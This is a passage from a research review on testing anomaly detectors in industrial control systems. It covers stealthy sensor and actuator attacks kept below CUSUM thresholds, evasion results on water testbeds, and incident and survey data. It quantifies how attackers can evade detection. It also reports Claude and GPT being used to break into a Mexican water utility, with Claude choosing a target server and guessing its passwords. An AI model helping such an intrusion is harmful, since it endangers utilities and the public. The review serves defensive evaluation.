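The water tank shows why the choice of test matters so much. Suppose both tests have a threshold of 0.05 m, and the attacker needs a gap of 0.3 m between the true and the reported level. The detector predicts each level from the previous reported one, so a gap that already exists adds nothing to the next residual. A stateless test therefore lets the gap grow by up to 0.05 m at every reading, and the attacker needs

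$$\frac{0.3}{0.05} = 6 \text{ readings}.$$

CUSUM lets the attacker use up the threshold only once. After that, the gap can grow only by the allowance δ, which is 0.002 m, at each reading. The number of readings $n$ must satisfy

$$0.05 + 0.002\,n = 0.3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 125.$$

With a reading every ten seconds, the gap takes one minute to build under the stateless test and about 21 minutes under CUSUM. The water takes five minutes to rise 0.3 m at the flows used earlier, so the stateless test doesn't slow the attack, while CUSUM makes it take about four times as long.

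Doubling both thresholds to reduce false alarms would cut these numbers by half for the stateless test, to 3 readings, and by a fifth for CUSUM, to 100. Doubling δ would weaken CUSUM more, because the attacker would then need only about 63 readings. δ has to be larger than the typical residual in normal operation, so a more accurate model of the plant allows a smaller δ, which limits hidden damage more tightly.

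In one of the simulations by Urbina and colleagues, the stateless test did better than CUSUM when the threshold was smaller than δ. But those thresholds produced a false alarm every 2.4 seconds on average, so no operator would choose them.

### Acid and overflow on the testbed

For the full pH experiment, the team compared three more detailed models, one linear (order 20) and two nonlinear (orders 50 and 100), all with CUSUM. A higher order lets a model represent more complicated behaviour. They ran ten undetected attacks, which lasted four minutes on average. The order-100 model allowed the least change in pH per minute at every false-alarm setting. An attacker would need over five minutes to reach pH 5 against this model, and less than three against either of the others. None of the models could keep the water above pH 5 indefinitely.

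A simpler linear model had detected every attack in the first tests that used CUSUM. An engineer who relied on those tests alone would have known little about how quickly a careful attacker could damage the membranes.

The result for the order-50 model is less clear. Urbina and colleagues graph one four-minute attack in which both nonlinear models kept the water above pH 5, which doesn't fit the figure of less than three minutes. The thresholds may have differed. The order-100 model did best in either case, but these results don't show how much better the order-50 model is than the linear one.

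All three detectors would also raise too many false alarms to be practical at the published settings. The curves cover only settings with up to about two minutes between false alarms, or at least 700 a day. An operator would need a much higher threshold, which would probably let the attacker reach pH 5 sooner.

The tank experiment used more practical settings. A mass balance describes the tank accurately, so the team compared only the stateless and CUSUM tests. They ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, the gap between the true and reported levels could exceed 0.3 m, enough for an overflow, unless the threshold was so small that it caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, the gap stayed below 0.3 m unless the threshold was large. A setting with one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any spill.

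The size of this advantage is uncertain. Urbina and colleagues describe a tank model with one-second steps, in which a gap growing by 2 mm a second would reach 0.3 m in two and a half minutes. The attacks lasted far longer, so they may not have used the full allowance, or the test may have used longer steps. But CUSUM also did better on the utility's traffic and in the grid simulation, so the ranking of the two tests doesn't depend on the tank alone.

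### Traffic from a working water utility

A large water facility in the United States let the team record more than 200 GB of its network traffic, mostly in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. The network connected 106 PLCs to a central computer. Of the signals, 91.5% never changed, 5.3% switched between discrete values, and 3.2% varied continuously.

The team used autoregressive models for the continuous signals, which predict a signal's next value from its past values. They then calculated how far an attacker could falsify a signal in ten minutes without triggering an alarm. For the same time between false alarms, CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the stateless test.

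They also tried to improve the models with relationships between signals. Mapping every control loop in the facility would have been difficult even with the operators' help, so they searched the data for correlations and found 4,310 significant pairs. For one pair with a correlation of 0.9996, a model of both signals limited the attacker more than a model of one. This result is close to a best case for the defender, because the pair was among the most strongly correlated and the attacker could falsify only one of its signals.

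The recording is good evidence about false alarms because it contains a real plant's noise, faults and daily routines. It can't show damage because nobody attacked the utility, so the false values never affected the PLCs, water levels or pressures. The "deviation" here is only the error in a reported number, and the study gives no safety limit for judging whether that error matters.

The testbed's false-alarm rate would also be too high for a utility of this size. One false alarm every 170 minutes is eight or nine a day, which seems tolerable for one tank. If each of the utility's 106 PLCs had one detector with the same setting, the control room would receive about 900 a day, or one every 96 seconds. The operators would have to raise the thresholds, and attackers could then do more damage undetected than the testbed result suggests.

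False alarms do more harm if the plant responds to them automatically. In earlier work, members of the team had designed a controller that ignores its sensors after an alarm and relies on the model's predictions instead. They checked that a false alarm could never lead this controller into an unsafe state. For a plant that responds automatically, the damage a false alarm can cause is a better measure than the time between false alarms.

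### Actuator attacks on a simulated grid

Urbina and colleagues couldn't test hidden attacks on SWaT's pumps because keeping the residual small would have required switching the pumps on and off rapidly, which would have damaged them. Instead, they simulated frequency control in a power grid, where the aim is to keep the frequency close to 60 Hz while demand changes.

Linear models that include the controller's commands limited the hidden deviation about ten times as well as autoregressive models did. With a proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency well away from 60 Hz while staying hidden. A proportional-integral controller, which also responds to accumulated error, brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, and the attacker could stay hidden only by reducing the attack to nothing.

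The frequency could still deviate a long way before it recovered. Measuring only the final deviation would therefore make these attacks look harmless under the second controller, although a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. False sensor readings had the same long-term effect with either type of controller.

The simulation continued even when the frequency reached values that a real grid wouldn't tolerate. Above 0.5 Hz, protection equipment would disconnect parts of a real network, which operators would notice. "Undetected" in this experiment means only that the anomaly detector raised no alarm.

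### Which setting suits which measurement

From this experience, Urbina and colleagues rank the three settings separately for each axis of their curve:

| Setting | Time between false alarms | Damage from undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data from a working plant | Well suited | Least suitable |
| Physical testbed | Partly suitable | Partly suitable |
| Simulation | Least suitable | Well suited |

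They count hardware-in-the-loop tests as simulations because a computer still calculates the process. A testbed falls between a simulation and a working plant, both in realism and in how freely its owners can attack it. It has real noise but is smaller and simpler than a working plant, and its owners can attack it only within limits.

Despite simulation's high rating, the damage it shows may not be realistic. Researchers can launch any attack in a simulation, but the simulated car described earlier moved sideways faster than a real car could drive. When a testbed can safely run an attack, the damage measured there is probably more reliable.

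Researchers who take the false-alarm rate from one setting and the damage from another also need to use the same detector and threshold in both, because otherwise the two numbers describe different detector configurations.

### How safety limits bias testbed results

SWaT has a drainage system, so the team could safely let a tank overflow. Many other attacks could injure people or break equipment, so researchers leave them out or stop them early. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects the results.

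Umer and colleagues used SWaT's 36 recorded attacks to generate new ones. A program searched the attack data for combinations of component states, such as an open inlet valve with the next stage's valve closed. It then discarded combinations that also appeared as rules of normal operation, which left 117,960 patterns. The researchers launched 24 of these, chosen at random, on the running plant. Nineteen had an effect, such as a rising water level or an overdose of chemicals. Two had no visible effect, and for the other three the plant was already in the state the pattern described.

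This gives an attack success rate of 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 91%. The study doesn't report whether a detector raised an alarm during these runs, so J could be anything from 0% to 79%.

Each run lasted two to seven minutes, partly because time was short and partly to avoid a major fault. In most of the tank attacks, the observed impwas a rising water level that "could overflow the tank", not an overflow. Counting these runs as successes assumes that nobody would have intervened before the tank overflowed. The two patterns without a visible effect ran for only three or four minutes, so they might have done harm with more time.

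Some of the effects may also have come from earlier attacks, because many runs began only two or three minutes after the previous one. After one attack ended, the level in the raw-water tank kept rising and passed 1,000 mm, although the limit is 800 mm. Returning the plant to the same starting state before each run would rule this out, but it would take much longer.

Short test runs can make an attack look stealthier than it is. Suppose the false level in the tank example produces a residual of 3 mm at every reading. With a δ of 2 mm, the CUSUM score rises by 1 mm per reading and passes the 50 mm threshold after about eight and a half minutes. A test limited to two minutes for safety would end before the alarm, but a real attack lasting an hour would trigger it.

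Safety limits tend to make testbed results understate damage and overstate stealth. Researchers can partly correct this by reporting how long each run lasted, why they stopped it, and how close the detector's score was to the threshold then.

Before the live runs, Umer and colleagues looked for their patterns in three recordings of normal operation and found between 1.4% and 2.6% of them. On the running plant, three of 24 patterns (12.5%) turned out to be normal behaviour. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the recordings don't cover every normal condition, so checks against them can miss patterns that are normal.

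### Hiding an attack in real time

In the live WADI trial, Erba and colleagues hid all four manipulations that the detector had caught when they were not concealed. The detector sampled 62 sensors every ten seconds, which gave even the white-box method enough time. That method had been too slow for some rows of the WADI recording, which had one row per second. Whether an attack can work in real time therefore depends partly on how often the plant's detector samples the data.

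The team also measured the detector's false-alarm rate in live operation. They trained it on 15 hours of normal data and then ran the plant for seven hours without an attack. The detector raised two ten-minute false alarms, or one every three and a half hours, which is similar to the rate at the setting Urbina and colleagues recommended for their tank. But the alarm was on for almost 5% of the time, whereas the same type of detector flagged about 1% of normal rows in the WADI dataset. A detector trained on longer recordings might have done better.

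The team only simulated the false readings, so the trial didn't test whether an attacker could deliver them over a real network. In 2024, Erba, Murillo and colleagues examined this step in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*. They simulated the water network used in BATADAL and connected it to emulated PLCs, which exchanged messages in a real industrial protocol. The attacker had to intercept and change those messages while the simulated plant was running. The setup includes network errors and the controllers' reactions, although it isn't a physical testbed.

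They hid several physical attacks in up to three ways: by replaying old values, by replaying whole network packets, or with the black-box method from the earlier study. The table shows the share of attack data that an autoencoder still flagged:

| Physical attack | No concealment | Replayed values | Replayed packets | Black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain tank 7 by switching off its pumps | 86% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
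| Drain tank 7 by falsifying its level | 100% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Overflow tank 1 by falsifying its level | 35% | 47% | 26% | – |
| Overflow tank 2 by opening its valve | 25% | 32% | 5% | 11% |

The first two rows describe the same physical harm, but one version was easier for the detector to catch. A success rate based on the water level alone would be the same for both.

When the attacker tried to replay packets for several values at once, network errors left some of the values stuck at an old reading. This mixture of replayed and stuck values hid the attack better than a correct replay did. For tank 2, the detector flagged 5% of the attack data and 5% of the normal data, so it could no longer distinguish them. But the detector used only sensor and actuator values. A network traffic monitor might have detected the errors, and J for a plant with both kinds of monitor could be much lower.

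One attack again shows why the undetected share isn't enough. A 31-hour attempt to overflow tank 1 went completely undetected, but the water never reached the overflow level, so the attempt counts towards U but not J.

In this study, the black-box method left 80% or more of rows flagged for the attacks on tank 7, whereas on the stored BATADAL dataset it had reduced the share from 60% to 14%. This difference doesn't reliably measure the gap between evasion on stored data and evasion in practice, because the two experiments used different physical attacks and separately trained detectors. The method also worked better on tank 2 than on tank 7. To measure the gap, researchers would have to apply the same concealment to the same attacks both on the stored data and over the network. Erba and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

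They review whether an intruder could realistically carry out nine types of earlier attack, and see serious obstacles for five. Some of these require examples of the plant under attack, which the intruder couldn't collect without raising alarms. Others require future readings, or changes to values that the plant has already stored. The attack by Zizzo and colleagues is among the five because it depends on an accurate forecast of how the plant will react.

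Three of the four types judged practical in the review come from Erba's own earlier work. Two of those three include white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the detector, and the review doesn't treat that assumption as an obstacle. The review's reasons are therefore more useful than its count of practical types.

### Is an all-knowing attacker realistic?

The adaptive attacker of Urbina and colleagues knows the plant model, the test and the threshold. The attacker in the grid simulation knows how much electricity customers will use in the next moment, which even the grid's controller doesn't know. No real intruder could know this, so one could object that the experiments measure a threat that doesn't exist.

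The objection is strongest for attacks on actuators. An attacker who falsifies a sensor chooses exactly the readings the detector receives, but one who manipulates a pump or a generator has to wait for the process to respond, and random disturbances may push the residual over the threshold. Urbina and colleagues expect real attackers to be more cautious for this reason and cause smaller deviations.

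Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019), in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, extend the objection to sensors. To use all the room below a CUSUM threshold, an attacker needs to know the threshold and the current sum. Ghaeini and colleagues argue that earlier work paid too little attention to this requirement. Noise that the attacker can't predict makes their estimate of the sum less accurate.

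But the measured damage is an upper bound, not a forecast. As with the theoretical bounds, if even the most capable attacker can't overflow the tank undetected, the operator doesn't need to know how skilled real attackers are.

The bound also depends on what the attacker controls. Urbina and colleagues assume a compromised sensor or actuator, and acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator could do unlimited damage without producing a residual. Their attacks maximise the deviation one step at a time, which may not do the most damage over a whole attack. The maximum over 10 or 20 such attacks is therefore an estimate of the bound, and the true worst case could be higher.

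Knowing the threshold may not help an attacker much against CUSUM. In the tank example, an attacker who knows it needs 125 readings to create a gap of 0.3 m. Without knowing it, the attacker can keep every residual at or below δ, so that the sum stays at zero, and needs 150 readings, which takes only about four minutes longer. Knowing the threshold would matter more against a stateless test, where it determines the size of every step.

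Ghaeini and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on a SWaT tank, aiming to make it overflow. The attack stayed below the CUSUM alarm without knowledge of the detector's threshold, though the attacker still needed a good model of the tank. The result suggests that an attacker with imperfect knowledge can come fairly close to the bound.

They then built a second detector that uses commands, readings, predictions and residuals over two-minute windows. The best of nine classifiers detected more than 99% of the attack samples, and more than 99% of the samples it flagged were attacks. Its false-positive rate was 0.04%, or about 35 false positives a day at one sample a second.

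These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would detect a new attack. It learned from labelled examples of the same attack, and random splits of the data can put neighbouring seconds of one attack into both the training and the test set. The attacker also didn't adapt to the classifier, so its 99% detection rate is comparable to the 100% that CUSUM achieved in the first pH tests, before Urbina and colleagues let the attacker respond to the threshold.

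## Incident reports and surveys from plant operators

The attackers in the testbed experiments started with control of some of the plant's data and, usually, a good model of the process. A real intruder has to obtain both, then get past the detector, the operators and any independent safety device, such as a relief valve that opens under high pressure whatever the controller does. Incident reports and surveys give some evidence about these steps, though most of it concerns ordinary intrusions rather than attacks on trained models.

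### From intrusion to damage

Suppose an attack on a plant's model succeeds in 90% of laboratory runs. The table tracks 10,000 intrusions into the office networks of plants that use this model. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Intrusions that get this far | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder enters the office network | 10,000 | – |
| The intruder can change the model's data | 1,000 | 10% |
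| The intruder knows the process well enough | 200 | 20% |
| The attack reaches its goal (the laboratory rate) | 180 | 90% |
| No alarm sounds, or it sounds too late | 120 | 67% |
| No independent safety device prevents the damage | 30 | 25% |

Only 0.3% of the intrusions do physical damage, although the laboratory rate is 90%. Of the 120 attacks in the fifth row, 100 raise no alarm and 20 raise one too late. If the safety devices stop three-quarters of each group, 30 attacks do damage: 25 that raise no alarm and five that raise one too late. The undetected success rate J would not count those five.

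Multiplying the percentages works here because each is a share of the intrusions that passed every earlier step. Rates from separate studies are rarely calculated this way. Suppose a survey found that 300 of the 10,000 intruders, or 3%, understood the plant's process. Multiplying 10% by 3% would predict 30 intruders with both access and knowledge, but the table has 200, because a group skilled enough to gain access is more likely to understand the process. The estimate of damaging attacks would then fall from 30 to between four and five.

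The design of a plant's network also affects several steps at once. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that the same intrusions were slower, easier to notice and easier to manage at sites with a defensible architecture. Good separation between networks therefore probably makes access harder, alarms more likely and late responses rarer. At a badly designed plant, several protections may fail together, and average rates would then understate the danger.

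### Three ordinary intrusions

Three recent attacks ended at different points in this chain. All three were ordinary intrusions that used methods such as password guessing, default passwords and remote access software. None of the reports describes a falsified input to a trained plant model.

The attempt on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, failed at the access step. *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how an unknown intruder used two commercial AI models, Claude and GPT, to help compromise the utility's office network in January 2026. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in control systems. Claude identified a server connecting the office network to industrial equipment as a valuable target, then tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control network.

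The attacker in Monterrey used AI as a tool. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records the case in a public database of AI incidents, so a count of AI incidents at water utilities would include it, even though nobody attacked a model that the utility used.

In Poland, an intruder reached the controllers of a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents, according to *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* by CERT Polska, the national incident response team. The intruder entered the plant's network on 18 December and explored it for a week. At about 7:00 a.m. on 29 December, the attack stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators began recovery half an hour later, while the intruder was still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Whether the attack succeeded depends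 on whether its goal was to stop the turbine or to cut off the heating.

The third attack, on the refrigeration system of an Israeli food plant in May 2026, destroyed equipment. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* draws on an investigation by the security firm Profero. The intruder changed setpoints and safety limits, forced valves open, and changed the central controller's password so that engineers couldn't undo the changes. Relief valves opened and released carbon dioxide, but the attack ruined three compressors. Engineers restored an older refrigeration system the same night, but the newer one took days.

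The same access let this intruder change the process, alter the alarm limits and obstruct the response, so treating these as independent obstacles would have badly understated the risk. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors. The relief valves probably couldn't have prevented that, because they are designed to release excess pressure.

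Whether this attack was "undetected" depends on which alarms count. ThreatCluster's *The War Between Wars* reports that the first sign was a temperature reading, not a security alert, and that the engineers who came to investigate expected a broken compressor. A study would count the attack as undetected if it included only a security detector's alarms, but not if it also included the thermometers in the cold rooms.

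Help Net Security argues that knowledge of the process separates attacks like this from the many that do little. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, is one of those that do little. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* found that a programming error kept it from activating and that it contained no working code for industrial controllers. But knowledge of the process may become more common. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a Dragos finding that several groups now map control loops and study how to disrupt them. In Monterrey, an AI model gave the intruder some of the knowledge they lacked, though Dragos says that current models don't provide new capabilities specific to industrial control.

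These attackers needed to understand the physical process, whereas laboratory studies usually vary what the attacker knows about the detector. Whoever attacked the food plant had to understand refrigeration, but nothing in the reports suggests that they knew a detector's threshold or gradient.

### Alarms that sound too late

Detection in the field is often slow. In a 2026 SANS survey, 696 practitioners caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. The decline may be smaller, because SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) gives the 2025 figure as "nearly half".

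An alarm gives less protection when detection is slow. If operators respond only after the damage, the attack counts toward the time-aware rate J(R) even though it raised an alarm. The tank in the earlier example overflows in ten minutes, so an alarm that takes several hours to reach someone who can act comes too late to prevent the overflow.

The 41% doesn't directly measure how long plants had to respond, though, because an intruder may wait before doing any damage. The intruder in Poland was in the plant's network for 11 days before the turbine stopped. If the plant had noticed within 24 hours, it would have had about ten days to respond. But a process alarm can be too late even if it sounds seconds after the first abnormal reading.

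Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, looked for attacks of this second kind. They studied three testbeds (a factory, a chemical process and a water treatment process) and ran the attacks on software copies of the controllers. When the detector raised an alarm, they cut off the attacker's access and started the plant's normal recovery procedure. In 392 of 517 attacks (76%), the procedure could no longer return the plant to a safe state, or caused a new hazard. All 392 raised an alarm, so none would count toward J.

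In one attack, recovery began too late to stop a water tank from overflowing. The alarm was set at a level of 90, and the tank could hold 100. When recovery began, the level had reached 96 and was rising by 1.5 units a second. The inlet valve took three seconds to close, which let in another 4.5 units. Across the testbeds, the median time left when the alarm sounded was between 5 and 18 seconds. Abbas and colleagues automated the recovery, and a human operator would probably have been slower.

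They then repeated the 392 attacks with two published detectors. One raised the alarm early enough in 28% of cases and the other in 20%.

The search was designed to find late alarms, so the 76% doesn't apply to attacks in general. When Abbas and colleagues used two other programs to generate attacks, only 7% of one program's attacks and 8% of the other's left the plant unable to recover safely. Earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment can change and additional recovery steps reduced the 392 cases to 111.

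The testbeds had no independent safety systems, which could have prevented some of the damage. Abbas and colleagues simulated an attack on a steam boiler with such a system, using the control program and 12 days of data from a commercial fertilizer plant. In the simulation, the alarm worked and recovery began immediately, but the water level kept falling until the protection system shut the boiler down. The shutdown prevented further harm but caused an unplanned stop in production. The plant's engineers confirmed that the problem was relevant, and the plant changed its recovery guidance.

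An attacker may also target the safety system, though only one known group has directly tried to subvert such systems, according to *Operational Technology Threat Report* (2025). The intruder at the food plant also changed safety limits, but those were settings in controllers the intruder already controlled. Such limits aren't an independent safeguard, so the last row of the table should not count them as one.

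### What detection figures leave out

The SANS survey also found that dedicated industrial detection platforms caught 38% of incidents, more than any other method. That figure would be the platforms' detection rate if every plant had a platform, but many don't. If only half of the incidents happened at plants with a platform, for example, the platforms caught 76% of the incidents at those plants. Respondents named budget as the main obstacle to wider use, with 43% citing it.

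A second SANS survey asked about attackers who use AI. *AI has ended the assumption* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 18% of respondents were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, and another 55% were somewhat confident. These answers are opinions and may not reflect how well the tools work. They also concern attacks like the one in Monterrey, so they can't show how well a plant would detect false readings designed to fool its own models.

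These surveys also do not give a false-alarm rate, which the recording from the US water utility could provide. Without that rate, a high share of incidents caught might come from a detector that raises alarms all the time.

Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University showed in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* that a single detection score can be misleading. They built a detector that first sorts continuous readings, such as a tank's level, into a few labelled ranges. They compared several ways of choosing the ranges, and the best one depended on the metric.

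One method, which puts about the same number of readings in each range, had an accuracy of 0.77 and a recall of 0.00, so the detector flagged practically none of the attack data. Its precision was 0.71, so it can't have raised many false alarms either. Since it flagged almost nothing, its accuracy mainly reflects the share of normal data in the test. Almost any attack on a plant with a detector this poor would go undetected, so going undetected there wouldn't be evidence of a stealthy attack. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* adds that a buyer can't know which metric the vendor optimised.

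Lenz and colleagues used a large language model as a detector on SWaT data. Monitoring the full plant at once took more memory than their 96 GB machine had. When they monitored each stage separately, the model raised alarms almost constantly on all but one stage, so operators couldn't have picked out the attacks.

A detector's false-alarm rate can also become outdated when the plant's network changes. In a simulation by Lenz and colleagues, interference on a wireless link left the average time between messages at about 46 milliseconds but raised the standard deviation from 0.37 to about 1.5 milliseconds. A detector that expects regular timing could mistake this variation for an attack.

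### False readings, but no fooled model

None of the incidents described here involved an adversarial input to a trained model in a working plant, and neither did the others that Help Net Security describes from a Kaspersky roundup of about forty attacks in the second quarter of 2026. These incidents are a small selection, not the result of a systematic search of incident databases, so they don't rule out that such an attack has happened.

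In January 2024, attackers made controllers at a Ukrainian heating company report incorrect measurements, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident*. The SANS Institute says that over 600 apartment buildings lost heating for two days. In 2026, US agencies found that intruders had manipulated the values on operators' screens at some American plants. Securonix, a security company, notes that these intruders used the equipment vendor's software and working credentials, so their connections looked like those of an authorised technician.

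These cases support the laboratory studies' assumption that intruders can change the data that people and controllers use, but they don't provide a success rate against trained models. They may also help explain why attacks on such models are hard to find. An intruder who can give a controller false values or open a valve directly has little reason to fool a model first, unless the attack must stay hidden for a long time.

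Adversarial attacks already have suitable targets in industry. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 37% of organisations had deployed or were testing AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the systems already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. If an attacker fools a model that can do this, its wrong output can change the process without any decision by an operator.

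### Attacks that nobody counted

The detection times in the SANS survey cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. If another 50 incidents went unnoticed for every 100 known ones, the share caught within a day would be 41 out of 150, or 27%, instead of 41%. Nobody knows how many incidents were missed, so the 41% is best read as an upper limit on the share of all incidents caught within a day, if the respondents' answers are accurate.

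A similar problem affects the finding that 58% of respondents had seen malware designed to evade industrial detectors. Respondents could report only malware that somebody had found, so their answers would omit the malware that was best at evading detection. Some respondents may also have labelled malware "evasive" simply because they found it late.

The Polish attack nearly went uncounted too. Contractors were working at the plant that day, and the staff first assumed that one of them had stopped the turbine by mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of other attacks on the same day, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. The attacker had damaged one controller, and the staff had erased the logs on others by resetting them to restore production quickly.

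Software can hide an attack for much longer. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program that researchers uncovered only recently, although its core parts date from 2005. It corrupted the results of engineering simulations without giving the engineers any sign of a problem. Fast16 resembles the attacks on prediction models more closely than the other incidents do, because the harm comes through a decision based on false results. But it altered the simulation software itself, not the input to a trained model.

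Public counts of attacks also miss cases for other reasons. In *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) found 57 attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They include only deliberate attacks that appear in public reports and that they judge genuine with high confidence, so they would leave out an attack mistaken for a worn-out pump. They say the total is certainly an underestimate.

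The SANS survey suggests how much the definition matters. Of its 696 respondents, 34%, or about 237, had an incident in the past year, and 72% of the incidents caused downtime. If each of those respondents had one incident, about 170 incidents would have caused downtime, three times the worldwide total that Ginter and colleagues found. But some respondents may work for the same company, and SANS also counts downtime of a computer system that may not have stopped production, so the gap can't show how many attacks the public record misses.

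Most of the 57 attacks also have little to do with fooling a plant's model. The count includes ransomware that stopped production by disabling office computers. Historically, only about 30% of cases involved direct interference with industrial equipment, which would be about 17 of the 57. Ginter and colleagues couldn't update that share for 2025 because 65% of the public reports didn't explain how the attack affected operations. The total can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it includes only attacks that had physical consequences and leaves out those that failed.

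Commercial interests may affect these sources as well. Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells hardware that separates networks, and the report recommends such hardware. The SANS Institute acknowledges sponsors for its main survey in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), and it presented the AI survey with OPSWAT, a security vendor (SANS Institute, 2026). Dragos sells industrial monitoring and concludes from Monterrey that plants need more of it. Companies that sell protection have a reason to stress the threat, though that doesn't make their figures wrong. Dragos's finding that the attempt on the control network failed is more convincing because a successful attack would have helped it more in promoting its products.

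CERT Polska recommends that plants report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Investigators could then compare failures across sites and perhaps recognise some attacks that look like ordinary breakdowns. Plants would have to save each controller's logs before resetting it, even when in a hurry to restart.
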